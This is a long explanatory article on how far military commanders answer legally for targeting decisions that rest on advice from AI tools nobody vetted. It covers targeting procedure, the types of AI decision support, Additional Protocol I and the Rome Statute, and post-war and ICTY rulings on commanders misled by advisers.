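# Commander accountability when decisions rest on advice from unvetted AI tools

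## Commanders, staff and AI tools that have not been vetted

Commander accountability is the body of law and service rules under which military officers answer for their command decisions, above all decisions to use force. A commander here is the officer with authority over a force or operation who makes the decision under discussion, whether a general running a campaign or a far more junior officer to whom the general has delegated the power to approve strikes. Very few commanders decide alone. Analysts, planners and lawyers advise them on the situation, their options and the law, and courts have long had to determine when a commander may rely on such advice and when relying on it is itself a fault.

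Some of the advice commanders receive now comes from AI tools, including some that nobody has tested for the job they end up doing. If such a tool is wrong and civilians die, somebody has to judge how far trusting it excuses the commander.

### What a staff does

A commander's staff, which includes analysts and legal advisers, prepares information, options and recommendations for the commander. In a US joint headquarters, which runs forces from several services, numbered directorates do this work. Under *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on choosing targets, the intelligence directorate (J-2) analyses the enemy and helps identify the most valuable targets, while the operations directorate (J-3) runs current operations. J-4 handles logistics, J-5 plans further ahead, and J-9 advises on the protection of civilians and protected sites. A military lawyer, the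 staff judge advocate, advises on the law of armed conflict (the treaty and customary rules on fighting wars) and on the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may use force).

US Army doctrine expects a staff to keep a running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is on course and the next one is feasible. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, staffs often give commanders raw data without the conclusions, recommendations and risks they need. The article also quotes the Army's warning that neglected estimates can lead to "flawed plans or bad decisions". So the human advice that people compare AI with varies in quality.

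Staff officers answer for what they produce. *Staff Positions* (2014), a Boise State University teaching text on army staffs, describes coordinating staff officers as "directly accountable" to the chief of staff and, through that officer, collectively accountable for the commander's whole field of responsibilities, except any area the commander decides to control personally. A commander who asks a chatbot a question and acts on the reply has arguably taken personal control of the matter, and there may then be no staff officer who answers for the advice.

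### From nomination to approval

Choosing what to attack is among the most formal of these processes, and bad advice can do the most harm there. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine divides it into a cycle of six phases, from the commander's guidance to the assessment of results. Within that cycle a single target moves through roughly these steps:

1. A component of the force (air, land or sea, for instance), a national agency or the commander's own staff proposes a person, building, vehicle or other entity as a potential target.
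2. Analysts open an electronic folder on the entity and collect intelligence on what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the entity joins a list of candidates.
3. If the commander sees a high risk of mischaracterisation, or thinks the entity may also serve civilians, intelligence agencies check the file. The doctrine's word for this is "vetting". It is optional, and it is a check on the target, which has nothing to do with vetting a tool.
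4. A validation board confirms that the candidate fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The board then adds the candidate to the joint target list or, where some limit applies (no cluster munitions, say), to a restricted list.
5. Components pick from those lists for a coming period, and planners merge the picks into one draft list in order of priority. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians, a job that normally requires training and certification.
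6. The commander approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes, and the units receive their orders.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) takes much the same approach. The task force commander chairs the validation board or delegates the chair, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind the target, so if an AI tool identified the target, somebody ought to ask at this stage how good the tool is.

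Several people can block a target. Analysts can hold back a weak file, and the board can turn a candidate down. Entities on the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected objects, ordinarily stay off the target lists. In the US system, strikes that threaten more civilian harm than a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the president for approval. In NATO operations, sensitive targets need approval at strategic or national level. Even after approval, the people carrying out the mission check whether the target is still valid, and they may have to cancel the strike.

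The lawyer and the intelligence agencies are in a weaker position because they only advise. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, the agencies' responses do not limit the commander's authority to attack and are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". This reflects the traditional role of advisers, who inform the decision while the commander remains responsible for it.

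The full sequence takes time and applies to what doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is for opportunities that come up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, when the same checks happen faster and partly in parallel. Time pressure also grows as a war goes on. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior US military official said that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared target list, and the question becomes how fast it can generate new targets. Software that finds targets quickly is most attractive at that point, when people have the least time to check it.

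### Classifiers, recommendation platforms and chatbots

A decision-support system is software that sorts data or makes recommendations for a human, who makes the decision. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) contrasts these systems with autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets directly, and finds them used mainly in target development, analysing strike options and executing missions. She disputes the common assumption that the systems' errors matter less because a human will catch them.

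How easily a human can catch an error depends a good deal on the kind of software. Image and signal classifiers have the narrowest task, which is to label what a sensor has picked up, such as a truck or a radar emission. Kreps (2025) recounts in *AI on the Frontline* that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by automating the detection of objects in video, went from training its algorithms to live operational use in under a year. An analyst with enough time can usually look at the same footage and disagree with the software's label.

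Recommendation platforms combine many sources to rank possible targets or propose new ones, so their output resembles the nominations that begin the targeting process. Kreps's examples are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to generate targeting recommendations on a very large scale. The output of these platforms is harder to check because it rests on a mixture of inputs that the user may never see. Experts can only suggest that Gospel draws on drone feeds, intercepted communications, surveillance and patterns of behaviour. Kreps argues that a commander who cannot trace the inputs cannot reliably explain why a strike took place.

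General chatbots run on large language models, which produce text in reply to a written request. They have no fixed task, so the same chatbot will draft a supply plan, summarise an intelligence report or offer a view on what a ship is carrying. Its answers look like staff papers because they are written in fluent prose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can mislead users by presenting wrong information with confidence and making up justifications for it. US personnel can use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). According to a senior official, the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

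Chatbot advice can reach a commander directly or through the staff. Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making* reports that Major General William Taylor of the US Army has described using the technology to analyse how he makes decisions. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), relaying a CNN report, describes an analyst at a special operations headquarters whose chatbot misjudged a Chinese vessel's cargo. When the advice comes through the staff, a commander may not know that a chatbot contributed to the briefing.

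### What "unvetted" means

An unvetted tool is an AI tool that has not been tested, legally reviewed and approved for the way it is being used. A tool can therefore be officially approved for one use and still be unvetted for another.

The clearest case of an unvetted tool is one that nobody approved for any use. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) reported that in January 2025 US Defense Department employees used the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from their work computers for at least two days before the department moved to block it. Kreps calls adoption from below, outside formal channels, "shadow" use. The usual worry about it is security. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reported that in June 2026 a US defence security agency warned that unauthorised tools could leak data. Kreps points out that shadow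 use is also a problem for accountability, because it does not produce the uniform records (time, model version, supporting evidence) that an investigator could later use to reconstruct how a decision was made.

A tool approved for office work may also end up in operations. The US Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since a 2025 executive order) accredited OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil for sensitive unclassified information and describes its purpose as document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. As Vincent explains, the accreditation is part of a scale that rates how safely cloud systems handle data, so it is not evidence that the model can tell a barracks from a school. Use can easily extend into operations because "planning" covers a great deal, and official guidance sometimes suggests operational uses. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness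 through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), an article for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, offers sample prompts for two earlier military AI tools. Most concern matters such as maintenance and route planning, but one is a request for high-value targets for a "fires" operation (an attack with artillery or similar weapons). Pharathikoune does insist that a subject expert review every answer.

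An approved tool may also be used on data or in conditions for which nobody tested it. A classifier trained and tested on desert footage may do badly over snow-covered forest, and the screen may not show that anything has changed. CSET says that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. An enemy can create such a setting on purpose by jamming or spoofing (sending false signals to deceive a sensor), and Kreps notes that rapid fielding leaves little time to test against either.

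In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a tool has been vetted. An official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Defense One in March 2026 that the company's main worry was that it had not validated its model as reliable for compiling targeting lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. The armed forces may have run their own tests, but a commander who assumed that Anthropic had checked the model for that task would have been wrong.

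### The ways a commander can be called to account

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case, presents a hypothetical in which an AI system takes over the work of several staff officers and recommends a strike at short notice. Its data on civilian movements are flawed, the commander approves, and the strike causes excessive casualties and fails to achieve its objective. The case treats responsibility as shared: developers must test the system, the military organisation must train its people, and commanders remain "ultimately accountable". That phrase covers several quite different procedures, and the same commander could face no penalty under one and lose a career under another.

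A criminal conviction requires proof of a forbidden act, such as an attack on civilians, and of the state of mind that the offence demands, such as intent or knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also stand trial over their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of those crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

Service discipline applies when someone breaches a military duty or order, such as a rule against unapproved software, even if no one was harmed. A serious enough breach can lead to a court-martial, so discipline overlaps with the criminal route. Administrative measures do not require an offence. A superior who has lost confidence in an officer's judgment can issue a reprimand, write a poor evaluation or remove the officer from command.

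In a civil claim, an injured person or bereaved family alleges that a legal wrong caused their loss and asks for compensation. The defendant is often the government, because many countries shield individual soldiers from personal liability for what they do on duty. Courts are often reluctant to hear claims about combat.

The state's responsibility is separate from the commander's. A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it, including that of its armed forces, breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make reparation, whether or not any individual is guilty. Punishing the commander does not release the state from that duty, and the commander can still be held accountable after the state pays.

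In the British scenario, the state might owe reparation and a superior might relieve the commander for approving the strike without a second source, while a prosecutor had no case because the commander honestly believed the civilians were elsewhere. The difficulty is whether any of those outcomes should change because the bad advice came from software, and whether such advice excuses a commander more than bad advice from a person, less, or equally. An officer misled by an experienced analyst can point out that the analyst had a track record, answered questions and stood to lose something by being wrong. An officer misled by a chatbot can say little of that, but may be able to say that the software took in more data than any analyst could and that the service itself had supplied the software.

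## What written law requires of a commander who acts on advice

The treaties on warfare contain no article on when or how far a commander may rely on advice. Lawyers have to infer the answer from the treaties' rules on attacks, crimes and the duties of superiors.

Two treaties matter most. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the 1949 Geneva Conventions, governs how the parties to an international armed conflict carry out attacks. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. The Protocol mostly imposes duties, many of which a commander can breach through carelessness. But most of the Statute's targeting crimes require intent or knowledge, so a commander who believes bad advice may break the law of armed conflict without committing a crime.

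### Verifying the target

Article 57(1) of the Protocol, on precautions in attack, requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. Operations include more than attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, so the duty plausibly covers a staff that is still collecting intelligence or drafting a target list. *When Intelligence Fails*, published by Just Security, gives the same reading in its legal analysis of the missile strike that killed at least 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A preliminary US inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible.

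The second paragraph of Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Because the duty covers planners, an analyst who proposes a building as a target without checking it may personally breach Article 57. The commander who approves the strike has the same duty, even after delegating the checking.

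Article 57 does not define "feasible". Natali Gbele, a legal scholar, explains it in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) as what is practicable or possible at the time, given the information, technical means and time available. If a spotter reports a mobile rocket launcher that is about to fire, the spotter's word may be all the verification that is feasible. A commander can do far more to verify a building that will still be there next week. At Minab, according to Just Security, officers reportedly relied on Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. The building had become a school about a decade earlier, and the change was visible in commercial satellite images, which is hard to reconcile with having done everything feasible.

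Gbele also cites the nearest thing to a written rule on advice, a passage in the commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions. According to the passage, commanders who attack from a distance normally depend on intelligence services and reconnaissance, but they remain responsible for assessing how reliable that information is. The commentary is influential but, unlike the treaty, does not bind states. Under its approach, commanders can act on others' findings without repeating their work if they have some basis for trusting the information, which means knowing at least roughly how old it is and where it came from.

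Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The equivalent rule for objects, in Article 52, is narrower. It requires an attacker in doubt to presume that an object is not contributing to military action, but only if the object is "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, school or place of worship. An old barracks with unknown new occupants might get no benefit from that presumption. Article 52 also limits military objectives to objects whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so advice that was right five years ago may prove very little.

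Neither article sets a threshold for doubt or specifies whose doubt counts. Suppose an analyst thinks a house is probably a command post, a colleague shortens this to "command post" on a slide, and the commander, who never hears the "probably", has no doubt. Article 57 binds the planners too, and it would be odd if a staff could avoid the presumption by leaving out its own uncertainty. The better reading is probably that a doubt held by anyone who plans or decides the attack counts, at least if the commander could have learned of it by asking.

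### Weighing civilian harm

Attacking a military objective can still be unlawful. Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I prohibit an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander normally relies on staff to forecast both the harm and the advantage. If the staff predict two civilian deaths and thirty people die, the outcome alone does not make the attack unlawful. But a commander who expected thirty deaths for a trivial gain acted unlawfully even if the building turned out to be empty.

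Under the reasonable commander standard, lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time. The phrase does not appear in the Protocol, and courts have had to work out what it means. The reliability of a forecast also depends on the verification behind it. According to Just Security, an officer who sincerely took the Minab school for an unoccupied military building might have expected little civilian harm, and the attack would then have looked proportionate. The question is then whether that estimate came from adequate precautions.

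After an attack is approved, Article 57 still requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the verification rule, this one is not limited to a particular group, so it applies to a missile crew as well as to a headquarters. Commanders must also consider advice that arrives after approval. A commander who arranged an operation so that no late warning could get through would struggle to show constant care.

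### Legal advisers and supervision

Lawyers are the only advisers the Protocol specifically provides for. Article 82 requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. It does not oblige a commander to consult a lawyer before a particular strike or to follow the advice, and no article protects a commander who does follow it. A lawyer's opinion also depends on the facts in the file. Just Security notes that a legal review at Minab based on the stale classification would not have caught the error.

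Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by people under their command or control, suppress breaches where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. Commanders must also ensure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that their forces know the rules. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* matches these duties to rules of customary law, so they also exist outside the treaty.

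In Article 87, "breach" covers any violation of the Protocol, criminal or not. A commander who learns that analysts are about to pass on unchecked targets, contrary to Article 57, therefore has to step in before any strike goes wrong. This is probably the Protocol's most direct control on the quality of staff advice, because it governs how staff work.

### When an unlawful attack is also a crime

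Article 85 of the Protocol classes only some violations as "grave breaches", which it treats as war crimes. The ICRC's *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that states must search for people suspected of grave breaches and prosecute them, or extradite them to another party with a case against them. Attacking civilians is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker must also know that it will cause excessive civilian harm.

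Article 8 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) sets a similarly high bar for war crimes in international armed conflicts. The table lists the Statute's main targeting crimes, and its provision on superiors in Article 28, beside the corresponding duties in the Protocol.

| Subject | Duty under Additional Protocol I | Criminal liability under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects |
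| Disproportionate attacks | Refrain if excessive civilian harm "may be expected" | Intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause "clearly excessive" harm |
| Doubt about status | Presume that the person, or the normally civilian object, is civilian | No separate crime |
| Subordinates' conduct | Prevent, suppress and report breaches | Failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander knew or should have known about |

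Under the rules in the second row, a commander who goes ahead when excessive harm was to be expected breaches the Protocol, but commits the crime only if they know the harm will occur. For the crime, the harm must also be "clearly" excessive and is weighed against the "overall" military advantage, so a defendant can count benefits beyond the single strike. The Statute's list of crimes for non-international armed conflicts does not include disproportionate attack.

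Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires a person to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the definition of the crime sets a different mental element. Intent towards a consequence means wanting to bring it about or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. On a literal reading, thinking that something might happen is not enough, although lawyers dispute whether consciously running a risk can ever be sufficient.

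Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building because an analyst has identified it as a barracks, but it is actually a clinic. The commander meant to hit that building but did not mean to attack a civilian object. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime", and this mistake does so. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If the analyst was obviously guessing and the commander never asked, the commander probably failed to take feasible precautions and still lacked the intent that the crime requires. Evidence that the commander privately suspected a clinic would make the case much harder, because the outcome would then depend on the disputed question of whether knowingly taking a risk counts as intent.

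Bad legal advice protects a commander much less than bad factual advice. If a lawyer wrongly advises that a hospital becomes a lawful target merely by treating wounded fighters, a commander who attacks it knows all the relevant facts and is mistaken only about the law. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is no excuse, though a mistake of law may be one if it removes the mental element. Article 33 can in limited circumstances excuse someone who was legally obliged to obey a superior's order, but it does not cover a commander who follows a staff recommendation, which is not an order.

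On the facts reported so far, the Minab attack appears to have breached these rules without being a war crime. Just Security considers the failure to verify a violation in its own right. It concludes that if the error came from stale data and nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, the attack falls well short of "intentionally" attacking a civilian object. It sees dereliction of duty, a US military offence that requires no such intent, as a more realistic charge.

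There is also disagreement about whether a careful but mistaken attack on a civilian object breaks the law. According to Just Security, the target must actually be a military objective, whatever the attacker believed. The United States holds that an honest and reasonable belief that the target was lawful is enough. A careless mistake is unlawful on either view. Each position has some support in the Protocol. Article 52 bans attacks on civilian objects without any exception for mistakes, but Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets only as far as feasible, which suggests that the drafters expected some careful attacks to go wrong. The choice between the two positions matters more to the state, which may owe compensation, than to the commander, because an honest mistake is not a war crime under either.

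### Command responsibility

A commander who approves a strike is responsible for it as the person who gave the order. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a factsheet on the subject, distinguishes this from command responsibility, which concerns crimes by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's version. For a military commander, a prosecutor has to prove that:

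1. the accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one;
2. the accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over certain forces;
3. those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try;
4. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to exercise proper control over them;
5. the accused knew or, in the circumstances at the time, "should have known" that they were committing the crime or were about to;
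6. the accused did not do what was necessary, reasonable and possible for someone in that position to stop or punish the crime, or to refer it to the competent authorities.

The fifth element departs from the ordinary requirement of intent and knowledge, as Article 30 allows with its opening words, "Unless otherwise provided". A court can convict a commander whose ignorance was culpable, so a mistake excuses less than it ordinarily would. Suppose that soldiers are killing prisoners and a staff officer assures the commander that the rumours are false. A commander who believes this does not know of the crimes, but a prosecutor can argue that a competent commander would have inquired further because the rumours were so specific or the staff officer was so close to the accused soldiers.

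Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, face a less demanding standard. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them, and the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. Just Security's discussion of Minab applies that standard to the military commanders, which makes Article 28 look harder to satisfy for them than it is.

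Even with the right standard, Article 28 would probably not apply to Minab because its third element requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. If the analysts and planners honestly believed that the school was part of the base, they committed no war crime, and the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one, however poor the supervision. The same problem will arise in most cases where the advice was honest but wrong. "Should have known" refers to subordinates' crimes, and it does not create a general offence of believing the wrong thing about a target.

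Under Rule 153 of the ICRC's study of customary law, commanders are liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" of subordinates' war crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Article 86 of the Protocol is closer to this wording than to the Rome Statute's, since it requires that superiors knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. Both wordings seem to require that some warning had reached the commander. The Rome Statute's "should have known" can more easily cover a commander who had no warning because nobody asked for reports. The distinction is not sharp, because the ICRC adds that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can also be liable, though it stresses that this is not strict liability and that a court cannot presume knowledge.

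Customary law is stricter on other points. The Rome Statute requires that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and the Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* list causation as a separate element. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, applying their own statutes, did not require this link. According to rulings that the Case Matrix Network collects, a commander who knew of a coming crime and let it happen also cannot make up for it by punishing the culprits afterwards. In these rulings, the tribunals looked for effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the conduct, and did not treat formal rank as decisive.

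### States outside the treaties

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. So none of the three was bound by it as a treaty when the war of February 2026 began.

Much of the Protocol's content also binds states that have not ratified it, as customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as legally required. Just Security treats the definition of a military objective and the precautions in Article 57 as custom, and Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* traces those precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study. According to an ICRC casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in non-international conflicts. A US or Israeli commander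 thus has broadly the same duty to check advice about a target as a commander from a state that has ratified the Protocol.

The presumption of civilian status has been more contentious. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual had denied that customary law contained one. In July 2023 the department updated the manual and announced that it now described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) called the change a reversal of a longstanding position. Lawfare cautioned that the change's impact depends on how decision-makers may overcome the presumption.

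Under the Protocol, the presumption applies "in case of doubt", so a commander who doubts a report that a house is an enemy position must still presume that the house is civilian. The American wording depends on what the available information indicates, so a single confident report might be enough to displace the presumption if the commander accepts it in good faith. In the same announcement, General Counsel Caroline Krass stressed that the law does not prevent timely decisions based on "good faith assessments" of the information available. How much the two rules differ in practice depends on how critically a commander has to assess a report before relying on it.

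Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Rome Statute, but the ICC can still try their commanders for crimes on the territory of a member state, because Article 12 gives it jurisdiction there whatever the suspect's nationality. The court can take a case only when the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or genuinely unable to investigate or prosecute it. A US federal court would apply national law. According to Just Security, the federal war crimes statute excludes liability for collateral damage and for harm from a lawful attack.

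### When the state must answer

Article 91 of the Protocol sets out the state's separate duty to make reparation. A party to a conflict that violates the Conventions or the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party. Neither text makes this liability depend on intent or knowledge. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, the Statute's rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states.

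When a commander acts on bad advice, the state therefore cannot avoid responsibility merely by showing that everyone acted honestly. If its planners failed to do what was feasible to verify a target, it has breached its obligations. The source of the mistake, whether an analyst, an old database or software, makes no difference because the state's own forces carried out the attack. If they took every feasible precaution and still hit a school, the outcome depends on whether an honest mistake can be a violation. The attack is a violation on the objective reading but not on the American one, under which any payment to the families would be voluntary.

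Article 91 creates no court or procedure for victims to collect compensation, and governments have traditionally made reparation claims against each other. Bereaved families usually depend on their own state to press a claim or on the courts of the state that carried out the attack.

States must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces and prosecute where appropriate, the ICRC explains under Rule 158 of the customary law study. No statute of limitations applies. Just Security argues that a credible allegation is enough to trigger this duty. That matters when advice is at issue, because investigators can seldom tell in advance whether they are dealing with a lie, a careless report or an honest mistake. Article 90 of the Protocol provides for a fifteen-member International Fact-Finding Commission that can examine such incidents from outside. It can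 act only if the states concerned have accepted its competence or give their consent, and it may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to.

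## Court rulings and inquiries on commanders misled by people or by older machines

Judges have rarely had to decide whether a commander was entitled to believe an adviser. Most commanders tried for war crimes had ordered or tolerated atrocities, and those who pleaded bad information usually meant that nobody had told them what their own troops were doing. Mistakes about the enemy, where staff advice matters most, tend to lead to an internal military inquiry instead of a trial. Judges have also been harder on commanders who did not know what their own troops were doing than on those who misread the enemy.

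### The trials after the Second World War

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before American troops landed. His soldiers then killed huge numbers of civilians and prisoners. His defence was that reports never reached him. No adviser had deceived him. According to the trial report in the Legal Tools Database, he testified that fighting the Americans took all his time, that Japanese communications were very poor, and that he could not inspect his units. His lawyers added that soldiers who broke his orders were unlikely to have told him.

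A commission of five American officers sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in December 1945. Its president observed that Japanese commanders admitted making no personal inspections or independent checks and seemed to "operate in a vacuum". The commission found that the crimes were widespread and that Yamashita had not controlled his troops as the circumstances required, but it never found that he knew of the crimes. His lawyers, pleading for clemency, called this a conviction for ordinary negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene in 1946. It held that he had a duty to take the measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances" to protect prisoners and civilians, but declined to consider whether he had done so, which makes the case a poor guide to how much a commander must find out.

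In the Hostages case, American judges at Nuremberg tried German generals who had commanded in south-eastern Europe. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges held that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at headquarters, because subordinates send them there for the commander's benefit. If a report is plainly inadequate, the commander must ask for another. Field Marshal Wilhelm List had received reports of thousands of unlawful reprisal killings and had called nobody to account, and the judges held him criminally responsible. The reports were accurate, so his staff had not misled him.

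Colonel General Lothar Rendulic, a defendant in the same trial, had a much stronger defense on one of the charges. In late 1944 he led the German retreat from Finland into northern Norway. Expecting Soviet troops to pursue him, he removed most of the people of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The pursuit was weaker than he had feared, and the judges accepted that in retrospect the danger had not existed. But they acquitted him on this charge because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

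Rendulic's information was poor because extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The information he did have pointed towards danger, since the Soviets had excellent troops behind him, several land routes open to them and ships that could land more troops. The judges also noted that foxholes and gun emplacements were still visible in Finnmark, which suggested that the Germans really had expected an attack.

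Lawyers now cite this as the Rendulic rule. The judgment excuses a commander's faulty conclusion if the commander reached it "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", so one who ignored half the available information would not obviously qualify. Lawyers sometimes cite the rule as though it protected any sincere commander. The judges may not have applied it properly themselves. Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, argue that the tribunal did not consider all the available information, and point out that the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. Despite the acquittal, Rendulic received 20 years for other crimes, as the Jewish Virtual Library records.

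The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) records that the judges in this case, also at Nuremberg, thought it unrealistic to expect a senior commander to follow every operational detail. He may assume that "details entrusted to responsible subordinates will be legally executed". He is guilty only if he personally failed, and poor supervision counts only if it amounts to a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what his subordinates are doing. The judges also refused to presume that every general knew what the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing squads, were doing behind the front. They wanted evidence about each defendant, including when he had found out.

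A field commander could also presume that someone competent had checked the legality of a superior's order, unless the order was criminal on its face or the commander knew it was criminal. According to an extract from the judgment published by PHDN, this covered orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications away from danger, because international law on the point was uncertain. The presumption is the closest these trials came to a ruling on legal advice. It is generous to commanders, but it protects only an officer who receives an order from above.

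The same judges did not let staff officers escape liability by pointing to their generals. They held that a staff officer who turns a criminal idea into a military order commits a crime, and that a chief of staff has a duty to keep the commander informed. A commander could therefore rely on the staff partly because its members had duties of their own and could themselves be sent to prison. The judges did not state that link, but they seem to have assumed it when they wrote of "responsible subordinates".

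### Warning signs and reasonable attackers

Half a century later, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) re-examined these trials in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. The prosecution argued that a commander who was seriously negligent in gathering information about subordinates should count as having had "reason to know" of their crimes. The ICTY Appeals Chamber (2001) disagreed. It found that whenever the post-war judges had spoken of a duty to know, the defendant had in fact received some warning. It therefore held that customary law imposed no general duty to know, at least as a basis for criminal guilt. Failing to set up a monitoring system might instead be a matter for military discipline.

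The warning can be slight. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The information must have been available to the commander, but the prosecution need not prove that he or she read it. Deliberately avoiding finding out is no defence. A later judgment in the Case Matrix Network's collection treats a commander's failure to punish earlier offences as possible evidence of such a warning. Under Čelebići, then, a commander who was badly informed and had no reason to suspect it has some protection, but loses it once there is something to follow up.

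The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003) sets out two tests for what an attacker may reasonably believe, although Galić himself was not misled by his staff. Under the first, nobody may attack a person if, given the circumstances and the information available, it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. Under the second, an attack is disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Major-General Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and his troops sniped at and shelled civilians for almost two years. The trial judges sentenced him to 20 years, and the appeal judges raised this to life in 2006.

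This is stricter than the Rendulic rule, because the commander must not only hold an honest belief but also have used the available information sensibly. On criminal guilt, the judges held that recklessness, meaning that an attacker accepts the possibility of hitting civilians, is enough for attacking "wilfully", while negligence is not. Yet they also required proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, and "should have been aware" sounds a good deal like negligence. The ICTY's own digest of the case has only "was aware".

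Two later acquittals concern how far a superior can leave a problem to somebody else. Ljube Boškoski was interior minister of what is now North Macedonia when police killed villagers and burned houses in Ljuboten in August 2001. His ministry notified an investigating judge and the public prosecutor of the deaths, but the notifications were poor. According to the ICTY judgment (2010), they described the dead as probable members of a terrorist organisation who had died in combat. The judicial authorities tried to visit the village, failed to investigate properly, and charged no one whom Boškoski could be said to have shielded by interfering.

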